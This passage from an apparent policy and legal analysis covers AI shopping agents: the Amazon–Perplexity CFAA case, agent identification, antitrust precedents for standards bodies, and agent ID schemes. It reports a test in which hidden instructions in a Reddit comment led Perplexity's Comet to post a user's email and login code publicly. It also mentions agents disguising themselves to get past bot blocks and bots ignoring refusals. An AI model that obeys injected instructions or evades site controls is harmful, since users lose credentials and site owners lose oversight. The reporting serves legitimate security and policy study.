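"We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI," the panel wrote. It limited its holding to access under the CFAA, as applied to this assistant on the evidence then before it, and left open whether Perplexity might be liable in other ways, including under tort law. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, welcomes the decision but notes that it doesn't overturn *Power Ventures*, so a company whose own servers log in to customers' accounts could still lose under that case.

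According to a footnote, the outcome "does not impair Amazon's ability to regulate access" through the terms its users accept. Another scraping case suggests that Amazon could enforce those terms in court. In 2022 the Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ, a company that copied public profiles from LinkedIn, in their CFAA dispute, but the trial court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. According to Ropes & Gray, hiQ eventually accepted $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction.

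Contract law may be harder to apply to Perplexity. Amazon's terms for agents address its users, including those who "allow, enable, or cause the deployment of an Agent", according to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*. Users accept those terms when they open an Amazon account, but Perplexity doesn't accept them each time somebody installs Comet. Amazon might argue that Perplexity agreed to them when it ran its own Amazon accounts in 2024, or that Perplexity induced customers to break their contracts.

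Amazon could also claim trespass to chattels, meaning interference with its property, in this case its servers. But California's Supreme Court ruled in 2003 that such a claim requires the interference to damage a computer system or impair how it works, and one customer's search for a charger is very unlikely to do either. WSGR Data Advisor mentions the US law against bypassing technical copyright protections as another possible basis for a claim.

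Law professor Eric Goldman, in comments added to McCarthy's post, recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster beat RMG, a company whose software helped ticket brokers buy seats quickly. As he understands it, the brokers ran the software while RMG relayed some of their requests through other network addresses to avoid blocks. He asks whether the Comet ruling would now mean Ticketmaster had to pursue the brokers instead, or whether RMG's defeat suggests that Amazon should win on other grounds.

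On 18 August, Amazon asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that website owners were "best positioned" to guard against harmful agents, according to MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026). The court refused on 10 September, as MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports.

On 21 September Amazon filed an amended complaint that relies on contract law. Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, reports that the complaint also accuses Perplexity of misleading the Ninth Circuit, alleging that server evidence contradicted what Perplexity had told the judges. The panel relied on Perplexity's servers not contacting Amazon's, so the question of access would reopen if Amazon can prove that they did.

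### Whether an agent has to identify itself

Kaba's letter demanded that Comet identify its agent and that Perplexity respect whatever Amazon then decided about it. He argued that Amazon needed to know which visitors were agents so that it could monitor them and protect customers' data. He cited security researchers who had found that Comet could follow an obvious phishing email to a malicious site and prompt its user for her bank login. He also complained that Comet might miss the best price or delivery option, and that it didn't offer customers the choice of adding an item to an existing delivery.

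The security argument is the strongest of these. If researchers discover a new way to hijack Comet, a shop that can recognise Comet's assistant can demand extra confirmation before taking an order. The price argument is weaker, because a customer can compare the assistant's choices with her own and stop using it.

Perplexity compared Comet with Apple's browser. MediaPost's *Watchdogs To Court* quotes its argument that when a Safari user visits Amazon, nobody thinks Apple has visited Amazon. But Apple doesn't choose what a Safari user clicks on. When Amazon blocked Meta's Muse, it made its own comparison with food delivery apps, which it said should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part. That doesn't fit well either, since a Comet user is shopping on Amazon's own site, in an account Amazon gave her. A closer comparison might be a human assistant who has borrowed her login, though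 such an assistant wouldn't send pictures of the screen to an employer elsewhere.

Amazon's requirement that agents identify themselves comes from its Conditions of Use. The Ninth Circuit didn't create such a duty, and no general US law seems to impose one. California has required some bots to disclose themselves since 2019, but only when they mislead a person in order to make a sale or influence a vote.

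Amazon presents identification as a minimum requirement, but it told the court that an honest user-agent string would let it block Perplexity's assistant. That gave Perplexity an incentive to disguise the agent, though it doesn't excuse doing so. A rule that agents must identify themselves will be hard to sustain if shops respond by banning all of them. Developers would have more reason to comply if shops promised to admit identified agents unless they misbehaved. Whether a shop can be made to deal with a rival is a question for competition law.

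Several groups supported Perplexity for reasons that go beyond shopping. EFF's *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which Mozilla and the open-source AI group EleutherAI joined, explained that only the user's computer contacts Amazon. The panel wrote that this explanation "articulates the nature of the system most clearly". A criminal law such as the CFAA is a greater threat to a volunteer who contributes code to Goose than to Perplexity. EFF says that the developers it advises often worry about the CFAA, even if they only make tools for other people to use.

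The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech group at Columbia University, were concerned about journalists and researchers, many of whom study online platforms with the help of volunteers who share access to their accounts. The Knight Institute argues that a broad reading of hacking law would threaten this work as well as shopping agents. On the other side, News/Media Alliance (2026), which represents publishers, filed a brief supporting Amazon.

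### Amazon's own shopping agents

Amazon also makes shopping agents, including Rufus, the AI assistant in its store. In April 2025 it began testing another, Buy for Me, which buys products from other companies' websites for customers using Amazon's app. In January 2026 some small retailers complained that Amazon had listed their products through this programme without asking them, and Amazon replied that they could opt out. That is a looser standard than the one it applied to Muse, because a small shop can opt out only after it discovers that Amazon's agent is selling its goods.

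Amazon told the trial court that its agent differs from Perplexity's and called the comparison a distraction, according to Mealey's *Amazon, Perplexity Wage Battle Over Importance Of Agentic AI Shopping Bots* (2026). The agents could differ in ways that matter to shops. An agent that identifies itself and stops when asked is easier to deal with than one that changes its disguise after being blocked. But Amazon's own Buy for Me makes it hard for the company to object in principle to an agent buying from a shop that hasn't approved it in advance.

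Amazon also has advertising revenue to protect. It earned about $56 billion from advertising in 2024, much of it from sellers who pay to appear high in its search results. An assistant that goes straight to the cheapest suitable charger bypasses those ads. Perplexity told the Ninth Circuit that Amazon wanted to promote its own AI tools and "bombard" users with ads (Atkins, 2026, *Amazon's Bot Ban Aims To Stifle AI Rivals, 9th Circ. Told*). That explanation clearly serves Perplexity's interests, and Amazon's security concerns may also be sincere. But because Amazon competes with these agents, it is a poor choice as the sole judge of whether they are safe.

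### From the courtroom to the filter

The ruling protects Perplexity from one kind of lawsuit but doesn't give its users a right to enter Amazon's store. Amazon can still block the assistant, and Ropes & Gray advise businesses like it to rewrite their terms to cover AI agents and to strengthen bot detection, limits on request rates and user-agent requirements. As hacking law applies less, access depends more on who can recognise an agent and what the customer's contract allows.

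An agent is hard to detect when it works in an ordinary browser, on a customer's home connection and in her logged-in account. A shop that can't reliably identify such agents has a stronger reason to require signatures from the agents it approves and to treat any other visitor that looks automated as hostile. Perplexity's victory could therefore increase demand for the allowlists that Cloudflare and the card networks maintain.

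The legal and technical incentives also conflict. WSGR Data Advisor recommends that agent companies avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their customers visit. Software on the user's machine, such as Comet or a local copy of Goose, is therefore in a better position under the CFAA. However, the recognition schemes favour hosted agents, so a website's filter is more likely to block an agent that runs on a laptop.

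The woman on the laptop also takes on more of the risk, because if she is the person accessing Amazon, she may be the one breaking its terms. Goldman asks whether Amazon could bring claims against users, including under the CFAA. The panel's concern about criminal liability makes a hacking claim against an ordinary shopper unattractive, and suing a customer over a phone charger would make little sense. Amazon could more easily close her account, and she would lose her order history and any subscriptions. Perplexity could afford to hire a large law firm and litigate for nine months to overturn an order against it, but few customers would do that to recover a shopping account.

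Researchers have already lost access in this way. A team at New York University asked volunteers to install a browser extension that recorded the political advertisements Facebook showed them. In August 2021, Facebook disabled the researchers' accounts without first getting a court order, saying the project broke its terms.

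## When a standards body excludes a rival: competition law

If a shop still refuses an operator's agent, as Amazon can refuse Perplexity's, the operator could turn to competition law (called antitrust in the US). An agreement between companies can break section 1 of the US Sherman Act, or Article 101 of the EU's governing treaty, if it restrains trade. A company acting alone to close its own platform breaks the law only if it already dominates a market and abuses that position.

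A consortium's standard counts as an agreement because its members often compete with each other. Two US Supreme Court cases from the 1980s are the main precedents. They concern boilers and electrical wiring, but their facts resemble what critics of agent standards fear.

### The boiler letter

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes safety codes. Its boiler code was advisory, but 46 states had adopted it. The code required heating boilers to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water runs low, because a dry boiler can explode. McDonnell & Miller (M&M) had dominated the market for these devices for decades. In early 1971 a smaller company, Hydrolevel, won an important customer from M&M with a device that included a time delay.

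John James, a vice-president of M&M, was also vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted this part of the code. According to the US Supreme Court's decision in *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982), he and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, drafted a letter asking ASME whether a device with a time delay met the code, and worded it to get a negative answer. Another M&M executive sent it. ASME's staff passed it to Hardin, as they did with all such questions, so Hardin answered a letter he had helped to write. He treated his reply as "unofficial", which let him avoid showing it to the rest of the subcommittee.

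The reply went out on ASME's stationery, signed by an employee who hadn't checked it. It warned that the water might fall to a dangerous level during the delay. The reasoning was poor because a device mounted high enough on the boiler could delay the cutoff and still stop the fuel in time. M&M's sales staff told customers that Hydrolevel's product failed the code.

Hydrolevel found out about the original letter months later from a former customer and demanded a correction. By then James was chairman of the subcommittee. ASME conceded that the code didn't forbid time delays, but it ended its reply with a warning that James had suggested, and buyers stayed away. ASME later investigated itself, failed to discover James's part in the original letter and praised him for being forthright. His role came out when he testified to a Senate subcommittee in 1975. Hydrolevel sued, and before the trial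 it sold all its assets for salvage value, except the lawsuit.

ASME argued that it shouldn't have to pay for what volunteers did for their own employers. The Court ruled against ASME by six votes to three. Justice Blackmun, writing for five of the six, held ASME liable because Hardin had "apparent authority", meaning that anyone who read the letter would think he spoke for ASME. Blackmun reasoned that if ASME were liable only for conduct it had approved, it would have an incentive to know as little as possible about its volunteers. The dissenters replied that ASME received 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about the boiler code alone, and that one fraudulent answer now exposed it to triple damages.

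The opinion doesn't discuss immunity for lobbying, because M&M had used the letter to influence customers, not a government. It leaves open a defence based on safety, since Blackmun noted that nobody was challenging an interpretation made in good faith and reasonably supported by health or safety concerns.

An agent standard could go wrong in the same way even if its text were fair, because someone has to decide whether a particular agent stores its keys safely enough, and that person may work for a competitor. ASME could have prevented most of the damage by making James and Hardin step aside and sending Hydrolevel's complaint to people who had no part in the first answer.

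### The packed meeting

In the other case, a group of companies took over the vote on the standard itself. The National Fire Protection Association publishes the National Electrical Code, which many state and local governments adopt with little or no change. Insurers, inspectors and testing laboratories also rely on it. In 1980 the code approved steel conduit, the tubing that carries electrical wires through walls, but not plastic conduit. Indian Head, which had begun to sell plastic conduit, proposed adding it. An expert panel agreed, so the proposal needed only a simple majority at the association's annual meeting.

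According to the US Supreme Court's opinion in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), Allied Tube, the largest US maker of steel conduit, and its allies responded by recruiting 230 people to join the association and vote no. Allied Tube alone recruited 155, including the wife of a sales director. The steel companies spent more than $100,000 on membership and attendance. At the meeting, group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits how and when to vote. None of the recruits spoke. The proposal failed by 394 votes to 390.

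Indian Head appealed to the association's board, which decided that the steel companies had got round the rules but hadn't broken them. Indian Head then sued. The jury agreed that Allied Tube had broken none of the association's rules, and found that it had acted partly on a genuine belief that plastic was unsafe. The concern had some scientific basis, because plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a high-rise fire. But the jury also found that Allied Tube had subverted the process and unreasonably restrained trade, and it awarded $3.8 million in damages, which would triple by law to $11.4 million.

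The trial judge threw out the verdict under *Noerr* immunity, a doctrine named after a 1961 case about railways that had campaigned for laws against their trucking competitors. Under the doctrine, companies may lobby a government for rules that hurt their rivals, even with deceptive publicity, without breaking antitrust law. Allied Tube argued that governments copied the code so closely that influencing the association was the best way to lobby them.

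An appeals court restored the verdict, and the Supreme Court agreed by seven votes to two. Justice Brennan accepted that Allied Tube had genuinely wanted to influence governments, and called the case "close to the line". He denied immunity because no government had given the association official authority, and because Allied Tube, which stood to profit from the result, had organised the vote that made the decision rather than just trying to persuade an independent body. The two dissenters thought the ruling would expose everyone who helps write safety codes to antitrust suits.

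The ruling is narrow. The damages covered only the sales Indian Head lost because buyers avoided a product that wasn't in the code, not those it lost because governments adopted the code. The Court also didn't decide whether packing a meeting is always illegal.

For agent standards, the distinction between persuading and deciding matters most. A company that asks NIST for rules that suit it is probably immune from antitrust liability, even if it hopes to disadvantage independent agents, but it has no such immunity when it votes in a consortium on a standard that shuts them out. Allied Tube's lawyer conceded that immunity would not apply if the association had given steel companies a veto. A guaranteed board seat is less than a veto, and buying one isn't illegal, but a consortium that sells such seats can't assume that following its own rules will protect it.

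### The tests today

Without immunity, a standard still isn't necessarily illegal. American courts treat some agreements, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal in all circumstances. They usually judge standards under the more forgiving "rule of reason", which the Supreme Court set out in three steps in a 2018 case about American Express:

1. The party that sues has to show that the agreement substantially harms competition in a market.
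2. The defendant can then show that the agreement has a benefit for competition, such as making products safer or letting them work together.
3. If it does, the party that sues can still win by showing that a less restrictive rule would have achieved the same benefit.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 further protects standards bodies by requiring courts to judge their standards work under the rule of reason. If a body notifies the government of that work in time, the Act also limits any damages it owes to the actual loss, instead of three times the loss. To qualify, a body needs open procedures, a balance of interests, due process, an appeals process and decisions by consensus. The Act doesn't protect the companies that take part, so it would not have helped Allied Tube. It also doesn't cover a company that runs its own approval programme.

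Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, a standard normally doesn't restrict competition if anyone in the affected market can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody is obliged to comply, and access is offered on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. A standard outside this safe harbour may still be lawful, but those who wrote it have to assess its actual effects. They can also defend a restriction by showing that it is indispensable to a benefit that consumers share.

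Both systems treat a standard more strictly when companies enforce it jointly. In *Radiant Burners* (1961), the maker of a gas burner alleged that its competitors had influenced the tests for an industry seal of approval and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to proceed. A railway that decides on its own to admit only certified agents faces much less legal risk than twenty travel companies that agree with each other to do so.

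### The price of approval for a small agent

Suppose a consortium creates a certificate for agents, and most large shops come to require it. Any operator can apply, but it must pay a $10,000 annual fee, undergo a $40,000 security audit each year, and have traffic of at least 100,000 requests a day. All figures are invented, and each user again generates 60 requests a day.

| | Agent with 1,000 users | Agent with 10 million users |
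|---|---|---|
| Fee and audit per year | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| Cost per user per year | $50 | $0.005 |
| Requests per day | 60,000 | 600 million |
| Meets the traffic minimum | No | Yes |

The cost per user is $50,000 divided by the number of users, so the small agent pays 10,000 times as much per user. If an operator earns $2 a year from each user, it needs 25,000 users just to pay for the certificate. The woman with the laptop would have to spend $50,000 before she could buy a train ticket. The rules don't mention small agents, and the consortium could truthfully say it treats every applicant alike.

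A bigger agent might need a bigger audit, but even an audit that cost ten times as much would come to about four cents per user.

A charity could pay a small agent's fee and audit costs, but it couldn't supply the 40,000 requests a day that the agent would still need to meet the traffic minimum.

An operator that sued in the US would first have to show harm to competition, not just to itself, which could be difficult. If ten large companies offer certified agents and compete hard for customers, a judge may conclude that the market is working. The operator's best answer would be that agents running on people's own machines are a separate kind of product, as plastic conduit was, and that losing them removes a check on hosted services' prices and their use of customers' data.

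Money is another obstacle. Indian Head could prove lost profits, but Goose is free, so there are no lost profits for a court to triple as damages. A court can order a defendant to change its rules without awarding damages, but somebody would have to pay for years of litigation first.

In the EU, the consortium would lose the safe harbour if its members promised to turn away uncertified agents, because the standard would then no longer be voluntary. It is also unclear whether the fee would be compatible with "fair" access, since the guidelines on this mostly concern patent licences. An identical fee for everyone is literally non-discriminatory, but it is hard to call reasonable if it far exceeds the cost of handling an application.

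### Which conditions are really about security

The consortium's lawyers would defend all three conditions as security measures, and the audit has the strongest claim to be one. An agent that holds payment credentials can do a lot of damage if someone steals its keys, and a shop can't inspect the agent's systems. *Hydrolevel* suggests that courts will respect a safety judgement made in good faith. But the audit would have to test things that matter for the risk. A full audit makes sense for an agent that stores thousands of customers' cards but is excessive for one that only reads fares. The consortium would also have to explain why it accepted only certain auditors, since costs of this kind helped to keep CAcert out of browsers.

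The fee is mainly a way to cover costs. It has a small security benefit, because a ticket tout who wants ten thousand identities would have to pay ten thousand times, but a refundable $20 deposit would also deter that. A charge of one cent per user would cost the small agent $10 and the large one $100,000, raising more than the two flat fees combined.

The traffic minimum is the hardest to defend, because an agent that makes few requests can do less harm to a website than one that makes millions. A consortium could rightly argue that it can't judge an agent's behaviour from a handful of requests, but it could admit a newcomer with a low limit on requests or purchases and raise the limit as the agent built up a record. Such an obvious alternative makes the third step of the rule of reason difficult for the defendant.

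The electrical code eventually took a similar route. In 1984 the association approved plastic conduit for buildings of fewer than three storeys, where the worry about high-rise fires didn't apply, and in 1987 it extended the approval to all buildings. The steel companies' safety concern had been real, but a rule restricting plastic conduit only in tall buildings would have dealt with it from the start.

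### When one company closes its platform

None of this helps much against a company that acts alone. In the US, even a monopolist usually has no duty to deal with its rivals, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Trinko* (2004). The main exception applies when a company voluntarily enters a profitable arrangement and later ends it, apparently to hurt the other side. Amazon never chose to admit Comet's assistant, so Perplexity would have trouble using this exception. A card network that acted alone in refusing to enrol an agent would have much the same defence.

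European law goes further. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on Google's refusal to admit an Italian car-charging app to Android Auto, its system for car dashboards. The court held that if a dominant company has built a platform for others to use, shutting out a rival can be an abuse even if the rival could survive without the platform. The company may still refuse if admitting the app would endanger the platform's security or be technically impossible.

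The clearest current test concerns WhatsApp, which Meta owns. Businesses can use a paid version of WhatsApp to talk to their customers, and AI companies had used it to offer their chatbots. In October 2025 Meta changed the terms. Digital Watch's *EU orders Meta to restore access for AI assistants* explains that the new terms restricted AI providers whose main service was the AI itself. A shop could still use a chatbot to answer questions about deliveries, but OpenAI could no longer offer ChatGPT on WhatsApp, while Meta's own assistant, Meta AI, remained available there.

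Italy's competition authority was already investigating how Meta had built Meta AI into WhatsApp. It ordered Meta to suspend the new terms while it examined them. The European Commission opened its own case in December 2025 and extended it to Italy in April 2026, which ended the Italian authority's power to apply EU law to the same conduct. The authority closed its case in June, according to *Meta*, a report by the Italian news agency Radiocor.

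Meta tried to settle the matter in March by readmitting rival chatbots to WhatsApp for a fee, and in May it offered them a free month. The European Commission considered the fee equivalent to the ban, according to Hancock's *Meta Gets EU Antitrust Order to Open WhatsApp to Rival AI Chatbots*. On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to restore free access. *Commission imposes interim measures on Meta to preserve free access to WhatsApp* (European Commission, 2026) says that Meta's conduct "at first sight" infringes competition rules and could seriously and irreparably harm a growing market.

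The Commission's reasoning resembles the Android Auto ruling. According to another Radiocor report, the Commission's view is that Meta appears to have dominated consumer messaging in Europe since at least January 2023, and that it refused access to something it had developed for others and previously opened to them.

Meta had five working days to restore the terms that applied before 15 October 2025. If it doesn't comply, it faces a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue. The EU's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, called Meta's fee "not economically sustainable for competitors" but gave no figures (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*). Meta said it would appeal and complained that the Commission was letting OpenAI and other very large companies use a product for free while ordinary European businesses paid for it.

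Meta has a point about who benefits. OpenAI can afford to pay something, and running a messaging service costs money. But a company that charges its competitors has an obvious reason to set the price too high, and a high price would hurt a start-up long before it hurt OpenAI. PPC Land's *EU forces Meta to reopen WhatsApp to rival AI assistants* reports that the Commission was concerned about smaller companies and new entrants, which might never recover from losing access to such a large platform.

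Meta also argued that technical pressures justified keeping the chatbots out, much as websites complain that agents overload their servers. The Commission rejected this argument, along with Meta's claims that rivals didn't need WhatsApp and that the fee had restored meaningful access. These findings are in the full decision, which the Commission had published by 21 October, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

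The Commission was still investigating in October and has yet to decide whether Meta broke the law. The temporary order lasts until the Commission decides, or until June 2029 at the latest, and Ribera (2026) has said she hopes to finish before then.

The Commission rarely uses this power. PPC Land counts only one earlier order under the same regulation, against the chipmaker Broadcom in 2019. The Meta order still came almost eight months after Meta changed its terms, which is a long time for a start-up to be without its customers, though fast by the standards of American litigation. The Supreme Court ruled for Hydrolevel eleven years after the boiler letter, when the company had no business left, and the electrical code had already approved Indian Head's product by the time Indian Head won.

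The WhatsApp case is a useful precedent for an AI company that a dominant platform first admits and then shuts out. It would be harder to apply to Amazon's store, which Amazon built for human shoppers and never opened to outside agents. It would also be hard to apply to Cloudflare, since handling about a quarter of the world's websites doesn't by itself establish dominance, and each customer can change the settings. The order still lets Meta check who its business customers are. It restores an interface for companies that supply AI assistants, so it gives no rights to a person who wants her own agent to read and answer her messages.

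## What a verified identity says about safety

Even a company that has to open its platform to outside agents may turn away those that would endanger its users. To do that fairly, it needs to know which agents are dangerous. Supporters of agent identity say verification would help, and researchers at universities and non-profit institutes have argued this most carefully.

### The case for agent IDs

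*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) compares an agent's ID to an aircraft's tail number, which leads to that plane's maintenance and incident records. It proposes an ID for each running copy of an AI system, such as one user's session, because two sessions with the same model can behave differently and an attacker may have hijacked only one. The ID would consist of an identifier and attributes such as test results, past incidents and links to any other agents that copy had started.

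Chan and colleagues give the example of an agent that malfunctions and floods discussion forums. If each forum only blocks the agent, it can continue elsewhere. If the agent has an ID, the forums can all report it to the company that runs it. The company sees several complaints about the same session, shuts it down and tells the user. In another example, an agent starts a group of helper agents to make scam phone calls. The phone company records their IDs, and the police follow the links back to the person responsible. Chan and colleagues concede that the police could also trace IP addresses, so the IDs might only save time.

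*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) adds incident reports and ways to reverse an agent's actions. Reports matter most for agents that people run at home, because no intermediary can monitor them and the sites they visit may be the first to notice a fault. The paper also stresses that tying an agent to a person needn't make the person's name public. For example, a trusted intermediary could hold the name and release it for a court case.

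Today's schemes perform only some of these functions:

| Function | What exists | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Tracing an incident to an operator | Web Bot Auth leads to a web address; Visa collects a legal name and contact address | Links between an agent and the helpers it starts |
| Warning others | Cloudflare's removals affect all its customers | A shared channel for incident reports |
| Withdrawing access | A site can block an agent; Cloudflare and Visa can act across their networks | A way for outsiders to stop an agent that is already running |
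| Attaching safety records | Cloudflare looks for a history of abuse; Visa has security requirements | Published test results and incident histories |

Withdrawing access is the most developed of the four, and it is becoming more precise. Rijo (2026) reports in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues* that sites can now act against one account behind a shared agent using a "Hashed User ID", a scrambled label for the account. A site can therefore block one abuser without blocking everyone who uses the same agent, and without learning anyone's name.

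The gaps in the table fit wider assessments. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agent infrastructure as less mature at detecting and remedying harm. Otsuka and colleagues similarly found that authentication was the most mature part of agent identity, while work on governance mostly diagnosed problems without solving them.

### How many agents identify themselves

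None of these functions works well if agents don't identify themselves. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 prominent agents chosen from 95 candidates. Each had to be a general-purpose product that people could use without programming skills. Each also needed either a large public following or a developer that was worth at least $1 billion or had joined one of several AI safety initiatives.

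Staufer and colleagues read the companies' websites, documentation and published papers up to 31 December 2025 but did not test how the agents behaved. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies sent substantive comments.

Seven of the 30 agents had a stable name and a published range of network addresses, so a site could check their identity. Six looked like Chrome running on a home or local connection. Only one, ChatGPT Agent, signed its requests. More than half fell into none of these groups, and 16 had no clear public statement about how they behaved on websites.

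The six agents are not necessarily disguised, because an agent that works inside its user's own browser will look like Chrome even if nobody meant to deceive. The Index counts products rather than traffic, and its entry conditions favour large companies. It provides very little information about how independent agents identify themselves.

Signing has spread since then. Lumar's *Web Bot Auth directory* notes that Amazon's AgentCore service now signs by default, but describes signing as still niche on the open web. *Meta's Muse agent gains a signed ID in a quiet test* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Meta began signing some of Muse's requests around 12 October 2026 without announcing it, and that the security company DataDome found that few of Muse's requests were signed.

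Those unsigned requests may make up much of the total. Southern (2026), in *Meta's Muse Now Sends Most AI Agent Requests One Security Firm Sees*, reports that Muse made most of the agent requests HUMAN Security observed in one month. If the wider web is similar, most agent traffic was probably still unsigned in autumn 2026, but this is an inference from two companies' data, and neither figure measures signed traffic across the web.

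### From "verified" to "safe"

Website certificates are a good test of how well a verified identity predicts conduct, because fraudsters have had decades to adapt to them. Phishing sites imitate real sites to steal passwords. The security company PhishLabs found that about 25% of them used encrypted connections, and so had certificates, in the third quarter of 2017. By the last quarter of 2020, 84% did.

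How much a certificate should reassure a visitor depends on how much more common certificates are among honest sites:

Odds of fraud after seeing a certificate = odds before × (share of fraudulent sites with one ÷ share of honest sites with one)

Firefox's figures for encrypted page loads, 58% in mid-2017 and 81% in early 2020, can stand in for the share of honest sites with certificates. The multiplier was then roughly 25 ÷ 58 = 0.43 in 2017, so a certificate cut the odds of fraud by more than half. By 2020 it was 84 ÷ 81 = 1.04, so a certificate barely changed the odds. The figures are rough, because one share counts sites and the other counts page loads. But the direction is clear, and it makes sense, because fraudsters got certificates too once they were free, and others broke into honest sites that already had them.

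The same could happen with agent signatures if sites begin to favour signed requests, since a ticket tout can sign as easily as anyone else.

Certificates are still useful because they encrypt the connection and make it hard to impersonate a domain, so a browser's warning about a fraudulent address applies to the right site. A stable name for an agent would similarly let people link incident reports to the right agent, but any reassurance about its safety would come from the reports.

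Checking conduct as well as identity doesn't help if the checks are weak. The American company TRUSTe sold websites a seal for good privacy practices. Chan and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Benjamin Edelman, who found that sites with the seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. Dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable, and TRUSTe's checks didn't keep them out.

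### Hidden instructions and ignored refusals

An honest operator's agent can also do harm if someone else takes control of it. In August 2025 Brave, which makes a competing browser, described a test of Perplexity's Comet. A tester asked Comet to summarise a Reddit page where one comment contained hidden instructions. Comet followed them. It looked up the user's email address, requested a login code, read the code in the user's Gmail account and posted both in a reply, where an attacker could have read them.

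Comet didn't sign its requests, but signing them would have made no difference to this attack. The software and its operator were the same before and after Comet read the comment, so every signature would have been valid. Staufer and colleagues found documented incidents or security concerns for eight of the 30 agents in the Index, including ChatGPT, the only one of the 30 that signed its requests.

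ChatGPT Agent was also one of only four agents with a published safety evaluation of the agent itself, not just the underlying model. A site that admitted only signed agents at the end of 2025 would therefore have admitted a relatively well-documented one. The link between signing and documentation probably won't last, since Amazon's service signs for any customer, even one that has tested nothing.

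Identified bots don't always respect a site owner's wishes. Digiday reports that TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI companies for access, found that 30% of AI bots' page requests in the last quarter of 2025 were for pages disallowed in robots.txt. For ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages to answer people's questions, the figure was 42%. People dispute whether robots.txt should apply to a bot acting for a person, but the site owners had refused this bot by name.

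### Identity and reliability

*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*, a working draft of September 2026, treats identity as one part of a larger claim. The draft is mainly the work of people at universities and MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks. It first describes the limits within which an agent is supposed to be reliable:

Scope = (autonomy, setting, permitted actions, prohibited actions, controls)

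The full profile then adds the evidence:

Profile = {scope, evidence, minimum standards, validity, identity}

For the woman's train ticket, the scope might be that the agent works only on the railway's site, may search for and buy one ticket, asks before each payment, may not change her account details, and has a £60 limit that her bank enforces. A tester can try to disprove this claim. If a malicious page gets the agent to change her address, the claim is false, however well the agent performed on other tasks.

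The profile also lapses after a set period or when something important changes, such as the model or the tools the agent can use. An identity credential has no such link to behaviour, so an operator could replace the model and keep signing with the same key. Safety documents also go out of date when models change. Chan and colleagues noted in 2024 that OpenAI had released new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model's risks and tests.

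The draft sets out three levels of assurance. An institution first describes its own agent, then tests it where it will be used, then has a qualified outsider run the same tests. A site could ask for the first level from an agent searching for fares and the third from one managing thousands of bank accounts. The profile is still a proposal for the financial industry, so nobody yet knows whether agents with good profiles cause fewer accidents.

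### What exclusion could cost

Chan and colleagues recommend only limited experiments with IDs, mainly for agents that move money or contact people. They argue that services should still admit agents without IDs, perhaps with a lower limit on requests. They also warn that people who run their own agents could be "locked out of services" unless someone makes IDs easy to obtain, as Let's Encrypt did for certificates.

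Shutting these agents out could lead them to pretend to be people, as some already do. Browser Use, an open-source agent in the Index, advertised that it could get past bot filters and browse "like a human". *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) compares the traffic of six web agents and finds that it increasingly resembles traffic from people's browsers but is still distinguishable. Skyvern's traffic was the closest match. Browser Use could be identified in 89% of its requests because it broke the rules for Sec-Fetch headers, which describe the kind of request a browser is making.

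It is much less certain that refusals cause bots to disguise themselves. *Full bot protection drops to 2.4% of popular websites, DataDome finds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that DataDome sent ten kinds of test bot to 21,491 popular sites, and 65.3% let all ten through. DataDome sells bot protection, so it benefits if sites look exposed, but if these figures are right, most sites give bots little reason to hide. The bots in TollBit's figures mostly kept their names and ignored the refusal. The best evidence that refusals lead to disguise is still Amazon's allegation that Perplexity released a version of Comet to evade its block within a day of being blocked.

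Defenders of strict rules can argue that when an operator disguises an agent that a site has refused, this confirms the site was right to refuse it. That is fair if the operator is a ticket tout, but less fair if the operator had no realistic way to get recognition. In both cases, the site finds it harder to slow down or report a misbehaving agent than if the agent had identified itself, because it must first detect an agent that looks like Chrome.

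### Testing without permission

Independent testers could also lose access to websites and AI models. This is conjecture for now, since there seems to be no documented case of an agent identity scheme shutting out a safety auditor. But companies have closed the accounts of people who tested their products. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, banned the artist Reid Southen after he tested whether it reproduced film stills. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024), by Shayne Longpre and colleagues, argues that fear of such bans discourages good-faith research on AI systems.

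Outside testing matters because the companies publish so little. Staufer and colleagues found no internal safety results for 25 of the 30 agents and no information about third-party testing for 23. Of the 240 safety fields in their survey, eight for each agent, 135 stayed empty.

Giving auditors their own credentials would work for many security tests and would help a site distinguish a researcher from an attacker. But a company that recognises its tester can behave better for the test, as it can when a signed crawler checks its site's prices. Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University uncovered the difference by measuring emissions on ordinary roads.

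### When an issuer fails

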